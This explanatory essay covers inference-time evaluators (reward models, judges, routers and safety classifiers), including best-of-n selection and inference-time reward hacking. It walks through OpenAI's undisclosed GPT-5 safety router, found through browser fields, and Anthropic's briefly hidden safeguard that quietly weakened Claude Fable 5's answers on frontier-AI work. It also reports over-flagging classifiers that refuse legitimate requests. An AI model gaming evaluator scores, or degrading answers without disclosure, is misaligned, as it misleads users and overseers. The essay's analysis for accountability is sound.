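# Why it is hard to know which evaluators AI services run when they answer

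## What an evaluator at inference is, and why its use matters

When someone types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, a large language model writes the reply. The model is a neural network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and training is the earlier process that set the network's internal numbers. A commercial service may also run other programs that screen the question, pick which model handles it, compare several drafts, or hold a draft back. The serving stack is everything between the request and the returned answer.

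An evaluator is a part of that stack that scores or classifies a request, a partial answer or a finished answer, and whose output affects what the user gets. It is separate from the answering model's ordinary text generation. Users see the answer but usually nothing about the evaluator that scored it, so they can't tell whether the model wrote only that answer or an evaluator picked it from sixteen attempts.

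### One request, step by step

When a user asks for a short program that sorts dates, a safety classifier may read the request before any model answers. The classifier is a model that flags requests or answers in prohibited or sensitive areas, such as weapon-making, so it should not flag this request. A router may then send the request to a small, cheap model or to a larger one. The router is an evaluator if it classifies the request itself, for instance by estimated difficulty. Some routers instead follow a fixed rule, such as giving paying customers the large model, and so are not evaluators.

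Evaluators can also act during generation. A classifier can score the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway, or a search procedure can try several continuations of a partial answer, score each, and continue from the best.

Now suppose the stack has the model write eight complete programs and must then pick one. A verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct, could run each candidate on some test dates. Verifiers can be very simple. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of evaluators, used small functions to check whether answers obeyed constraints such as avoiding the letter "u".

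Most requests, such as those for a eulogy or advice about a landlord, allow no such check. Developers can instead use a reward model, which is trained to give an answer a numerical score that represents its quality. They collect pairs of answers in which a person or an automated method has marked the better one, then fit the scores so that the probability of answer 1 beating answer 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, so it does a similar job without special training.

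Malik and colleagues ranked reward models and judges together, mostly on sets of one good answer and three bad ones, where guessing gets 25%. The best reward model averaged 84.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5. On precise instructions, they scored only 66.3 and 61.9. Errors were not rare, though these are 2025 models and newer ones may well do better.

Finally, a classifier may read the winning program and block it. The service can then refuse the request or fall back to a second model.

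Evaluators have three uses: selecting among candidate answers, gating requests or answers by allowing or blocking them, and routing requests to one model or another. The type of component doesn't determine its use. For example, a reward model can select the best of eight drafts, or gate answers by blocking any that score below a pass mark.

The definition excludes a lot of scoring. A reward model used only to train the network is not an evaluator at inference. A classifier that reads stored conversations the next day is not one either, even if its flags get an account closed, because it runs after the answer has been sent.

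Two cases are borderline. Many models now check their own work while they reason, writing something like "wait, that fails for leap years" before they answer. This can change the answer a great deal, but it doesn't count as an evaluator because the text is the answering model's own and no separate component scores anything. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers passing through the network as it computes. Probes are harder to categorize because they may run on the same hardware in the same pass as the model, but a probe is still a separate component with its own output. It counts as an evaluator if that output can stop or redirect the answer, and as monitoring if the output is only logged.

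### Why alignment researchers ask

In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, much of the worry about evaluators comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A reward model's scores may track quality well on typical answers, but a process that searches for the highest score will also find the unusual answers on which the scores are wrong.

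An evaluator's errors also matter in training, but they reach users differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training in which the reward model scores the current model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. The reward model's errors reach users only through what the trained model learned from them, and the developer can test that model before release. At inference, the evaluator has to handle whatever users type, including requests unlike anything in its own training data, and each mistake directly affects the answer a user receives.

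Training a model and selecting among its answers require different things of a reward model. Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the model is likely to produce, because the gradient that drives training is then close to zero. Selecting the top-scoring answer requires only that the scores rank the answers correctly, however small the gaps. In practice, Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark tracked success at selection well, but the best reward model for training depended on the setup, and one built from a different model family than the model being trained could do markedly worse. So even if we know that a company trained with a good reward model, we can infer little about whether it runs one in deployment, or how well that would work.

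*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a well-known essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, seems to make this worry smaller. Turner disputes the assumption that models trained by reinforcement learning end up trying to maximise reward. In that kind of training, a program scores the model's actions and adjusts the network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Turner argues that the score only strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in the bin, training strengthens its machinery for recognising and moving rubbish. If it later discovers the button that delivers reward, training will not have taught it to seek the button, because it had never done so before. Turner also notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such. A note he added in 2023 restricts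 the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without planning through a model of the environment.

Turner made a parallel case about planning. He compares a boy who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work. Only the second has a reason to fool her. A mind of the first sort may well compare a few plans and choose the one that looks best, but it isn't seeking a high rating. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he concludes that an agent's values need not survive a determined search for their weak spots, because they guide its decisions and are not what it optimises.

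In a forum thread, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a contributor replied by pointing to best-of-n sampling, which generates n candidate answers and returns the one an evaluator scores highest. This literally optimises for reward, whatever the model is like. In a later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner writes that he expects reinforcement learning not to produce, for example, an AI that searches at inference time for whatever its reward model scores highest. Best-of-n is a crude version of that search, and an engineer can add it to a serving stack with a few lines of code.

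This is consistent with Turner's claim about trained models, but that claim doesn't offer the same reassurance about the whole system. Even if a model doesn't optimize for high scores, the program running it can rank everything it writes by score, and then the evaluator has to be robust.

Another contributor to the thread doubted the claim about models too. A network trained by a simple method on a two-choice game will keep picking the choice that used to be rewarded. But a recurrent network trained the same way, and given its history of rewards, can learn to switch after a handful of failures with no further training, so something inside it is now tracking reward. Turner has since granted that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, which weakens one of his original arguments. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce reward optimisers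 spontaneously.

Whether a company has put a reward model around a trained model is an ordinary factual question, unlike the argument over what goes on inside trained models, which may take years to settle. Yet the people debating it were guessing. One participant in the same thread, after admitting to not being sure, said that models trained on human feedback have a powerful critic in training and that it was "probably there too" in deployment.

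### Frequency is not pressure

Even if the company confirmed that it runs an evaluator when the service answers, that would not tell us how strongly the evaluator influences the answers, and the number of times it runs is a poor guide to this.

The usual measure of an evaluator's effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model alone gives answer x, and P(x) the probability that the service gives x once the evaluator has acted. Then KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evaluator has made each answer, averaged over the answers the service gives. It is zero if the evaluator did not change the probabilities, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

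For best-of-n the calculation is short. Line up all the answers the model might give by score, so that each has a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that line. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, bunched towards the top. Putting that density into the definition gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties and repeated answers can only lower the result, so this is a maximum. For n = 16 it is about 1.84 nats.

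Now take a gate that passes 95% of the answers a model would give to some prompt. The surviving answers keep their relative odds, and each becomes 1/0.95 times as likely as before. The divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. (That describes the answers that get through. Someone who gets a refusal has had the answer changed completely.)

| Evaluator's action on one prompt | KL divergence, nats | Most it can multiply any answer's probability |
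|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | up to 0.19 | 2 |
| Best of 16 | up to 1.84 | 16 |
| Best of 512 | up to 5.24 | 512 |
| Gate passing 95% of answers | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Gate passing 1% of answers | 4.61 | 100 |

A service could run the 95% gate on every request and best-of-16 on only one request in fifty. On any request where both ran, best-of-16 could shift the answer about 36 times as far as the gate. But a gate can also shift the answer further than best-of-16 does, as in the last row of the table, where nearly every answer to the prompt is objectionable.

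The right-hand column shows why pressure matters for Goodhart's law. If one answer in a thousand is wrong but written in a way that the reward model scores above everything else, the model alone gives that answer 0.1% of the time. Best-of-16 returns it about 1.6% of the time and best-of-512 about 40%, because it only needs to appear once among the candidates.

### What happens when selection goes too far

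Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this effect in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answer each test question up to 512 times, and returned the answer scored highest by a reward model trained on the public OpenAssistant data. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers per question grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a harder and more varied set, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

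One of their examples shows the kind of scoring error that selection exposes. An answer to a word problem about three people's laundry contained lengthy working, but it halved the wrong person's load and so reached the wrong result. The reward model placed it in the 99.8th percentile. A short, correct answer to another problem, in the required format, ranked far lower.

Yu and colleagues also tested a fix that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical output. This kept GSM8K accuracy at 81.1% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1% with 512 candidates, but adding the reward model lowered accuracy to 11.0%. These results come from a 3-billion-parameter model and a modest reward model. They show that the mechanism is real, but not where accuracy would peak with a large company's evaluator, or whether the commercial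 modes that run several attempts ever get near that peak.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define inference-time reward hacking as occurring when, past some threshold, optimizing harder for an evaluator's score keeps raising the score while true quality falls. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In the abstract, they call this rise and fall in true quality "inevitable" for methods like best-of-n, but their theorem shows less than that. Under its conditions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it could also improve steadily or decline from the first step. The outcome for a given service depends on how the evaluator's errors relate to its high scores, and measuring that requires examples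 whose true quality is known.

Their paper also covers a softer version of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. A single setting controls how strongly the scores affect the odds, and at high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. When the setting is zero, every candidate has the same chance, so the reward model still scores every candidate for every answer, but its scores don't affect which one is picked.

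An outsider therefore does not know whether an evaluator is present, how often it acts, or how strongly it shapes the answer when it does. A company that announces a reward model in its serving stack settles only the first question. Settling the second would require a count of the requests the evaluator touches. Settling the third would require the number of candidates, the selection rule or the pass rate. An outsider is unlikely to be able to infer these from the answers, because training a model against a reward model can produce much the same answers as using the reward model to select among candidates.

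## OpenAI's GPT-5 router and the safety switch users found in September 2025

OpenAI removed part of this uncertainty when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and described the new ChatGPT as a system of several models with a router in front of them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the models' testing and safeguards, describes a fast model that answers most questions and a reasoning model that works through harder ones at length before replying. The router picks between them as each request arrives.

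OpenAI said the router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools such as web search, and the user's stated intent, as when someone types "think hard about this". It keeps training the router on how often people prefer one response to another, on measured correctness, and on when users switch models, which suggests the router picked the wrong one. Once a user hits a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model takes over, but that switch follows a fixed rule and involves no evaluator.

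### Scoring a request before there is an answer

OpenAI hasn't published the router's decision rule. A simple one would estimate, for a request x, the probability q_R(x) that the reasoning model's answer will be good and the probability q_F(x) that the fast model's will be. It would then choose the reasoning model whenever

q_R(x) − q_F(x) > c,

where c stands for the extra cost and delay. For the capital of Peru both probabilities are close to 1, so the fast model gets the question. For a tricky proof they might be 0.7 and 0.3, and the reasoning model gets it if c is below 0.4. The real router may compute nothing so explicit, but training on switches, preferences and correctness should give it some learned estimate of which model will do better. That estimate makes it an evaluator.

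The router scores only the request, so it can't detect when the fast model has answered a question badly. It also puts much less selection pressure on the answers than best-of-n sampling does, because whichever model gets the request writes one ordinary answer. Goodhart's law can still apply through training. If people prefer flattering replies, a router trained on their preferences may learn to favour whichever model flatters them.

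The choice of model can matter a lot. OpenAI tested both models with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave an unsafe response 0.5% of the time and the fast model 6.6%. The rate for ChatGPT as people actually used it would depend on s, the share of such prompts that the router sent to the reasoning model:

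unsafe rate = 0.5% × s + 6.6% × (1 − s).

If s was 10%, the rate was about 6.0%. If s was 90%, it was about 1.1%.

OpenAI's description of the router omits either model's share of traffic, the thresholds and the architecture, so the router could be a small language model, a probe or something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, published a year later, gives little evidence of how any router divided traffic. It reports that the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings to capture "the vast majority of usage", but many people use those settings because they chose them or never changed the default.

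Specialists outside OpenAI also had to guess how the router worked. For *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) spoke to Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies routing. He believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but couldn't confirm it. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 had also used a router. Customers mostly complained about losing control. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, and it soon let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported.

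### From "acute distress" to "sensitive and emotional topics"

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced another job for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The router would soon send "some sensitive conversations", such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reece (2025) quoted this passage with approval on his blog. OpenAI was under pressure over users in mental health crises, and The American Bazaar linked the plan to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after allegedly using ChatGPT to validate his paranoia.

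On 27 September users reported on X that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had never documented. ChatGPT did not tell them about the switch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*. Users had also found what looked like another hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for prompts that might be requests for something illegal.

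By the next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "new safety routing system". He wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He added that the system decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model "when asked".

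This was broader than the example OpenAI had given on 2 September, since many people are emotional without being in acute distress. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described how furious many paying customers were at losing the model they had picked, and dev.ua reported that they couldn't turn the switch off. Still, OpenAI had announced this kind of routing 25 days before users noticed it, though it had not announced the new model's name or how widely the switch would apply.

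### Reading the data sent to the browser

When ChatGPT's website shows a reply, the server sends the browser the text along with labelled fields for the page's code to use. Anyone can read these fields with the developer tools built into a browser.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), signed only "Lex", gives the most detailed account of these fields. It examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. In the exchanges that ChatGPT had switched, `is_autoswitcher_enabled` was "true" and `auto_switcher_race_winner` was "autoswitcher". The field `model_slug`, which holds the short name of the model that replied, was "gpt-5-chat-safety".

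This is good evidence that something other than the standard GPT-5 model answered. OpenAI's server wrote the label, and the company had no obvious reason to invent a model name where few people would look. Other users reported similar results, and Turley confirmed the switching. But the name could refer to a separately trained network or to an existing one with different instructions. The phrase "race winner" suggests that the switcher competes with some other process, perhaps on speed, but this is also a guess based on a name.

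Lex sent these prompts to GPT-5-Auto, a setting that lets ChatGPT choose the model. So the 48 exchanges don't show the switch overriding a user's choice of model, though OpenAI had said it would do that and other users complained that it had.

ChatGPT rerouted the prompt "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus", where Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot. It also rerouted a question about how the language model's view differed from Nexus's. Neither prompt expresses distress, so either the switch fired on some harmless messages or something earlier in the conversation triggered it.

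Lex then tried to work out what had triggered the switch. ChatGPT left "Distil that last reply for me" with GPT-5 but rerouted "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex calls this a direct A/B test and concludes that the router reacts to personal framing. That may be right, but the prompts differ in the praise, the name and the rest of the wording, and Lex reports only one result for each. If ChatGPT had rerouted half of this user's messages at random, there would have been a one-in-four chance of the same result. A better test would repeat each prompt dozens of times in fresh conversations and change one thing at a time.

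Even that might not be enough now. OpenAI has since described "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them later. If the switch also uses them, two people could type the same words and be treated differently.

Lex's conclusions go far beyond the data. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable" and the router an "over-fitted para-social relationship moderator", and raises the possibility of deceptive trade practices. Lex also presents guesses about why each prompt triggered the switch as findings, and used another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to parse and analyse the exchanges. The supposed contradiction with the 2 September post is weaker than Lex suggests, because OpenAI had given acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation, not as the only trigger.

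A collection of silly switches also doesn't show the classifier's error rate. OpenAI wrote in the system card that conversations involving emotional dependency or distress appeared to be rare. Suppose that 100 messages in 100,000 show acute distress, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would switch 90 distressed messages and 999 others, so about eleven in twelve switches would be mistakes. Users could therefore find many absurd examples even if the classifier handled 99% of ordinary messages correctly.

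I made those numbers up for illustration, so to speak, and so would anyone outside OpenAI.

Measuring the error rate would take a sample of messages chosen without regard to whether ChatGPT had switched them to another model, with each one labelled for distress. Forty-eight exchanges from one person who was testing the switch aren't enough to estimate that rate, or how often ChatGPT switches messages overall. OpenAI may also have set the threshold for switching low on purpose, since missing a suicidal user is far worse than sending a cheerful one to a more cautious model.

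### OpenAI's reasons, and a quick change of destination

OpenAI justified the switch by citing the way it trains its reasoning models, a method called deliberative alignment that encourages slower and more thoughtful answers. The company said this makes the models safer, more consistent and harder to manipulate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*. The jailbreak results in the system card fit that claim, although they don't test conversations with distressed people.

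On 3 October 2025, six days after users found the switch, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to handle conversations about distress better. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations. It would therefore send them to Instant whenever the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that help would arrive faster. The entry gives no test results. Because of the change, what users had learned from browser data in September about where the switch sent conversations was out of date within days.

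### The router after GPT-5

OpenAI had planned from the start to merge its fast and reasoning models into one. Over the following year it removed most of the automatic switching for hard questions but kept it for safety.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic switch to reasoning for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI said it did this to maximise choice, in a note reproduced in the retailer Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. OpenAI retired GPT-5 itself from ChatGPT in February 2026. Paying users kept automatic switching as an option, which moved into a configuration menu in March, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, 9to5Mac reported that Instant and Thinking would both run on GPT-5.6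 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider for how much the model thinks.

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users. It wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". OpenAI repeated this in the October version of its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and warned that typing "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level. By late November, OpenAI had removed the sentence about safety from that page but had not said there that the safety switching had stopped. Business customers still had a setting that let ChatGPT think longer on its own.

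OpenAI does not promise in any of these 2026 notices to tell users when a safety switch happens. The 2025 promise that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked is of limited use, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking. And because the system routes each message separately, the question "which model are you?" may go to the default model, which could correctly name itself without revealing which model wrote the previous reply. OpenAI does promise to notify users in a different case, when its safeguards against misuse temporarily restrict their usage.

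Browser fields came up again in August 2026, in a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. A user who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol reported that a field called resolved_model_slug read "gpt-5.5-mini", while the label on the reply still said 5.6 Sol. In the reply that closed the thread, someone writing on behalf of OpenAI's team explained that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models, even on a paid plan, but declined to give details of the checks and did not address the label. If the user read the data correctly, the label that customers see was wrong, and the correct model name was in a field that OpenAI can rename or remove at any time.

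## Claude Fable 5: safeguards first hidden, then reported in each response

ChatGPT's users had to find model names in browser data that OpenAI had never documented. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a guide to the fields its servers attach to each response, and several of these fields record what a safety classifier did. But in June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to be undetectable in the response, and it began reporting the safeguard in each response only after researchers and developers objected.

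On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights (the network's internal numbers) but more safeguards, went on general release. Users could see when most of the new safeguards acted. For example, if a classifier flagged a request about cyberattacks in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

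Requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train a new model or designing AI chips, were handled differently. Anthropic described this safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and has since rewritten that paragraph. The original wording survives because people quoted it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length. Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less effectively.

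Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a service could switch on for only some requests. In the quoted passage, Anthropic doesn't explain when it used each method or how much worse the answers became.

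Whatever the method, an evaluator first had to pick out the requests. It worked much like a router, sending those requests to a weakened version of the model. But Fable 5 still wrote the answer, so the label "Fable 5" would have been accurate. Looking up the model name, as ChatGPT's users had done, would not have revealed the evaluator.

Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), stated that automated checks ran on every request and listed three areas in which they blocked requests: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A developer who read only the guide would have had no reason to suspect that another safeguard weakened answers without blocking them.

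### The reversal

Objections began within hours, some of them to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the top model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. He proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its own model for such work while everyone else keeps access (Fortune, 2026).

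Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Both comments appear in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Ball's phrase goes further than Anthropic's description, which mentioned limited effectiveness, not planted errors. The difference may be small for someone relying on the answer, because a weaker answer can contain more mistakes and the user has no special reason to look for them.

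On 10 June, US time, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. Developers whose programs send requests to the model through its API would get a reason for each refusal. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

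The hidden version was probably in use only very briefly. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has an 11 June entry saying that the company had updated the safeguard's behaviour and the text describing it. On 12 June Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced in August.

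The revised card is a poor record of what happened. In the main passage on safeguards, Anthropic describes only the visible fallback and omits the three methods and its estimate of how many requests the hidden safeguard would affect. It kept a short section on the first version because of questions about the model's welfare, and there it refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Someone who first read the card a week later could learn that Anthropic had replaced an earlier safeguard, but would need someone else's quotation to learn how it had worked.

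### Why hide a safeguard?

Anthropic wanted the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but less well protected. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the most worrying developers to ignore them. These concerns are reasons to withhold the help, but they don't explain why Anthropic should do so secretly.

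Anthropic explained the secrecy when it apologized, in a post from its developer account that Willison (2026) copied in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company wrote that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible one can be "targeted more narrowly", which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

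This argument is reasonable up to a point. When a refusal is visible, everyone, including people with bad intentions, learns that the classifier objected to that request. If the developer expects people to use that information, it has to flag a wider range of requests to keep the same protection, including more innocent ones. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so it can flag a narrower range and inconvenience fewer people. Anthropic's visible classifiers did flag innocent requests at launch. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy".

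Anthropic also warned that making the safeguards visible would lead to more false positives while it improved the classifiers. frb posted the full statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. By September, however, Anthropic counted frontier development among the categories with the fewest false positives. This suggests the visible safeguards didn't have to stay broad for long, although it also fits Anthropic's claim that robust safeguards take time, and the company is the only source for the comparison.

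One argument against hiding the safeguard is that it can mislead researchers. If it quietly weakens Fable 5's answers on a task in training infrastructure, someone testing the model on that task will publish a false result, and anyone who repeats the test will get the same false result. One developer who replied to Anthropic's post wrote that hiding the safeguard had made it impossible to know whether test scores were comparable, but that people could now filter results by the model that had answered each prompt.

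Anthropic's test results show how useful this disclosure is. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal, and that Opus 4.8 then finished the task. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same network, this fallback is the obvious explanation for most of the gap between them. Without the refusal figure, a reader might conclude that the released model was worse at coding.

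Hidden safeguards can also make people doubt answers that the safeguards didn't affect. Anyone doing machine learning work who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened the answer, and had no way to check. Earlier in 2026, developers had already complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse. Announcing a hidden safeguard gives such people a new explanation for every disappointing answer. A notice at least lets those who receive it switch to another tool or contest the decision.

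Announcing the safeguard in the card also gave up some of the protection of hiding it. A rival lab that read the card knew that Fable 5's help with training systems might be unreliable. Ordinary users who didn't read the 319-page card were the least likely to know. Leaving the safeguard out of the card would have protected it better but been much worse for users, so Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it.

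### Finding three requests in ten thousand

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company described the safeguard on the day of release, so nobody needed to discover it by experiment, but readers can use the estimate to work out how hard that would have been.

Let p be the share of requests affected and n the number of requests in a random sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected request is

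1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.03% of requests are affected (p = 0.0003), a sample needs about 10,000 requests (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997) to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. A sample of 1,000 would include none about three times in four.

A tester could include affected requests in a sample without recognising them. A sample of 10,000 would contain three on average, and nothing in the responses would mark them. The tester would have to notice that three answers were worse than they should have been, when a language model gives many bad answers for ordinary reasons.

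A tester could not realistically detect the safeguard from the overall success rate. Suppose Fable 5 normally succeeds at 80% of the requests and the safeguard cuts this to 60% for those it affects. In 10,000 requests, the safeguard would reduce the number of successes by 0.6 on average, or 0.006 percentage points, while chance alone moves the total by about 40 either way. Detecting a drop that small at two standard errors would take roughly 180 million requests, even if the tester knew the normal rate exactly.

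Anthropic expected the affected requests to come from a few organisations, so a sensible tester would sample from those rather than at random. Suppose 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected requests. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard affected about 30% of their requests, and a tester would need nine of their requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, it affected about 3%, and the tester would need about 100. So a safeguard that affected almost no requests across the whole service could still affect a model-training lab daily.

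That lab would still have trouble recognising the safeguard. It could see that Fable 5 was poor at the lab's work, but a model can be poor at specialised work without any safeguard. The clean test would be to compare Fable 5's answers to the same requests with the safeguard on and off, but the lab couldn't turn it off.

Early prototypes of the safeguards might have been easier to notice. In the section on model welfare, Anthropic reports that they caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs of distress compared with the unmodified model. Anthropic took these measurements out of concern for the model, not to test whether users would notice, so they are only weak evidence that the weakened answers looked normal.

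### What a response records now

Anthropic has since documented its visible safeguards in detail in *Refusals and fallback*. If a classifier blocks a developer's API request to Fable 5 before the model has written anything, the developer's program receives a successful response with no text and with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal".

A second field, `stop_details`, contains a category and a short explanation. The five named categories are "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" for work on competing AI models, "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to copy out the model's private reasoning, and "general_harms" for other breaches of the usage policy. The "frontier_llm" category belongs to the visible safeguard that replaced the hidden one. The launch-day guide did not list this category.

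The category is sometimes empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal result when a refusal doesn't match any named category. Bricken and colleagues explained at launch that the value "refusal" also appears when the model itself declines, and that the category identifies the classifier responsible. A refusal with an empty category is therefore not good evidence of a separate classifier.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic's apps switch to another model by default, but the API does so only if the developer has asked for a fallback. After a fallback, the response's `model` field contains the name of the model that wrote the answer, such as "claude-opus-4-8", instead of Fable 5. A marker in the response also shows where the switch happened and which category of refusal caused it.

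The most complete record is the `usage.iterations` list, which has an entry for every attempt. If Fable 5's classifier blocks a request and Opus 4.8 then answers it, the list includes both attempts and each one's token count. Developers can use these lists to count how often classifiers blocked their requests, which users of OpenAI's router had no documented way to do.

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. It now charges for these refusals in the biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction categories, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. A researcher whose harmless request is refused under one of these categories pays for both the refusal and the fallback model's answer.

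Anthropic justifies the charge by the low number of false positives in those categories. Its developer documentation refers to "low volumes of false positives", while *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* refers to the lowest false positive rates. These are different measures, and neither page gives the figure a charged customer would care about, the share of refusals that are mistaken. As with ChatGPT's safety switch, that share can be large even if the classifier seldom flags harmless requests, because harmful requests are rare too.

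After a fallback, the API stores which model took over for about an hour. If the developer has fallback switched on, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it avoids a refusal that would probably be repeated. These later responses carry no marker of a switch, because no model declined on that turn. The `model` field and the attempt list still show that the fallback model answered.

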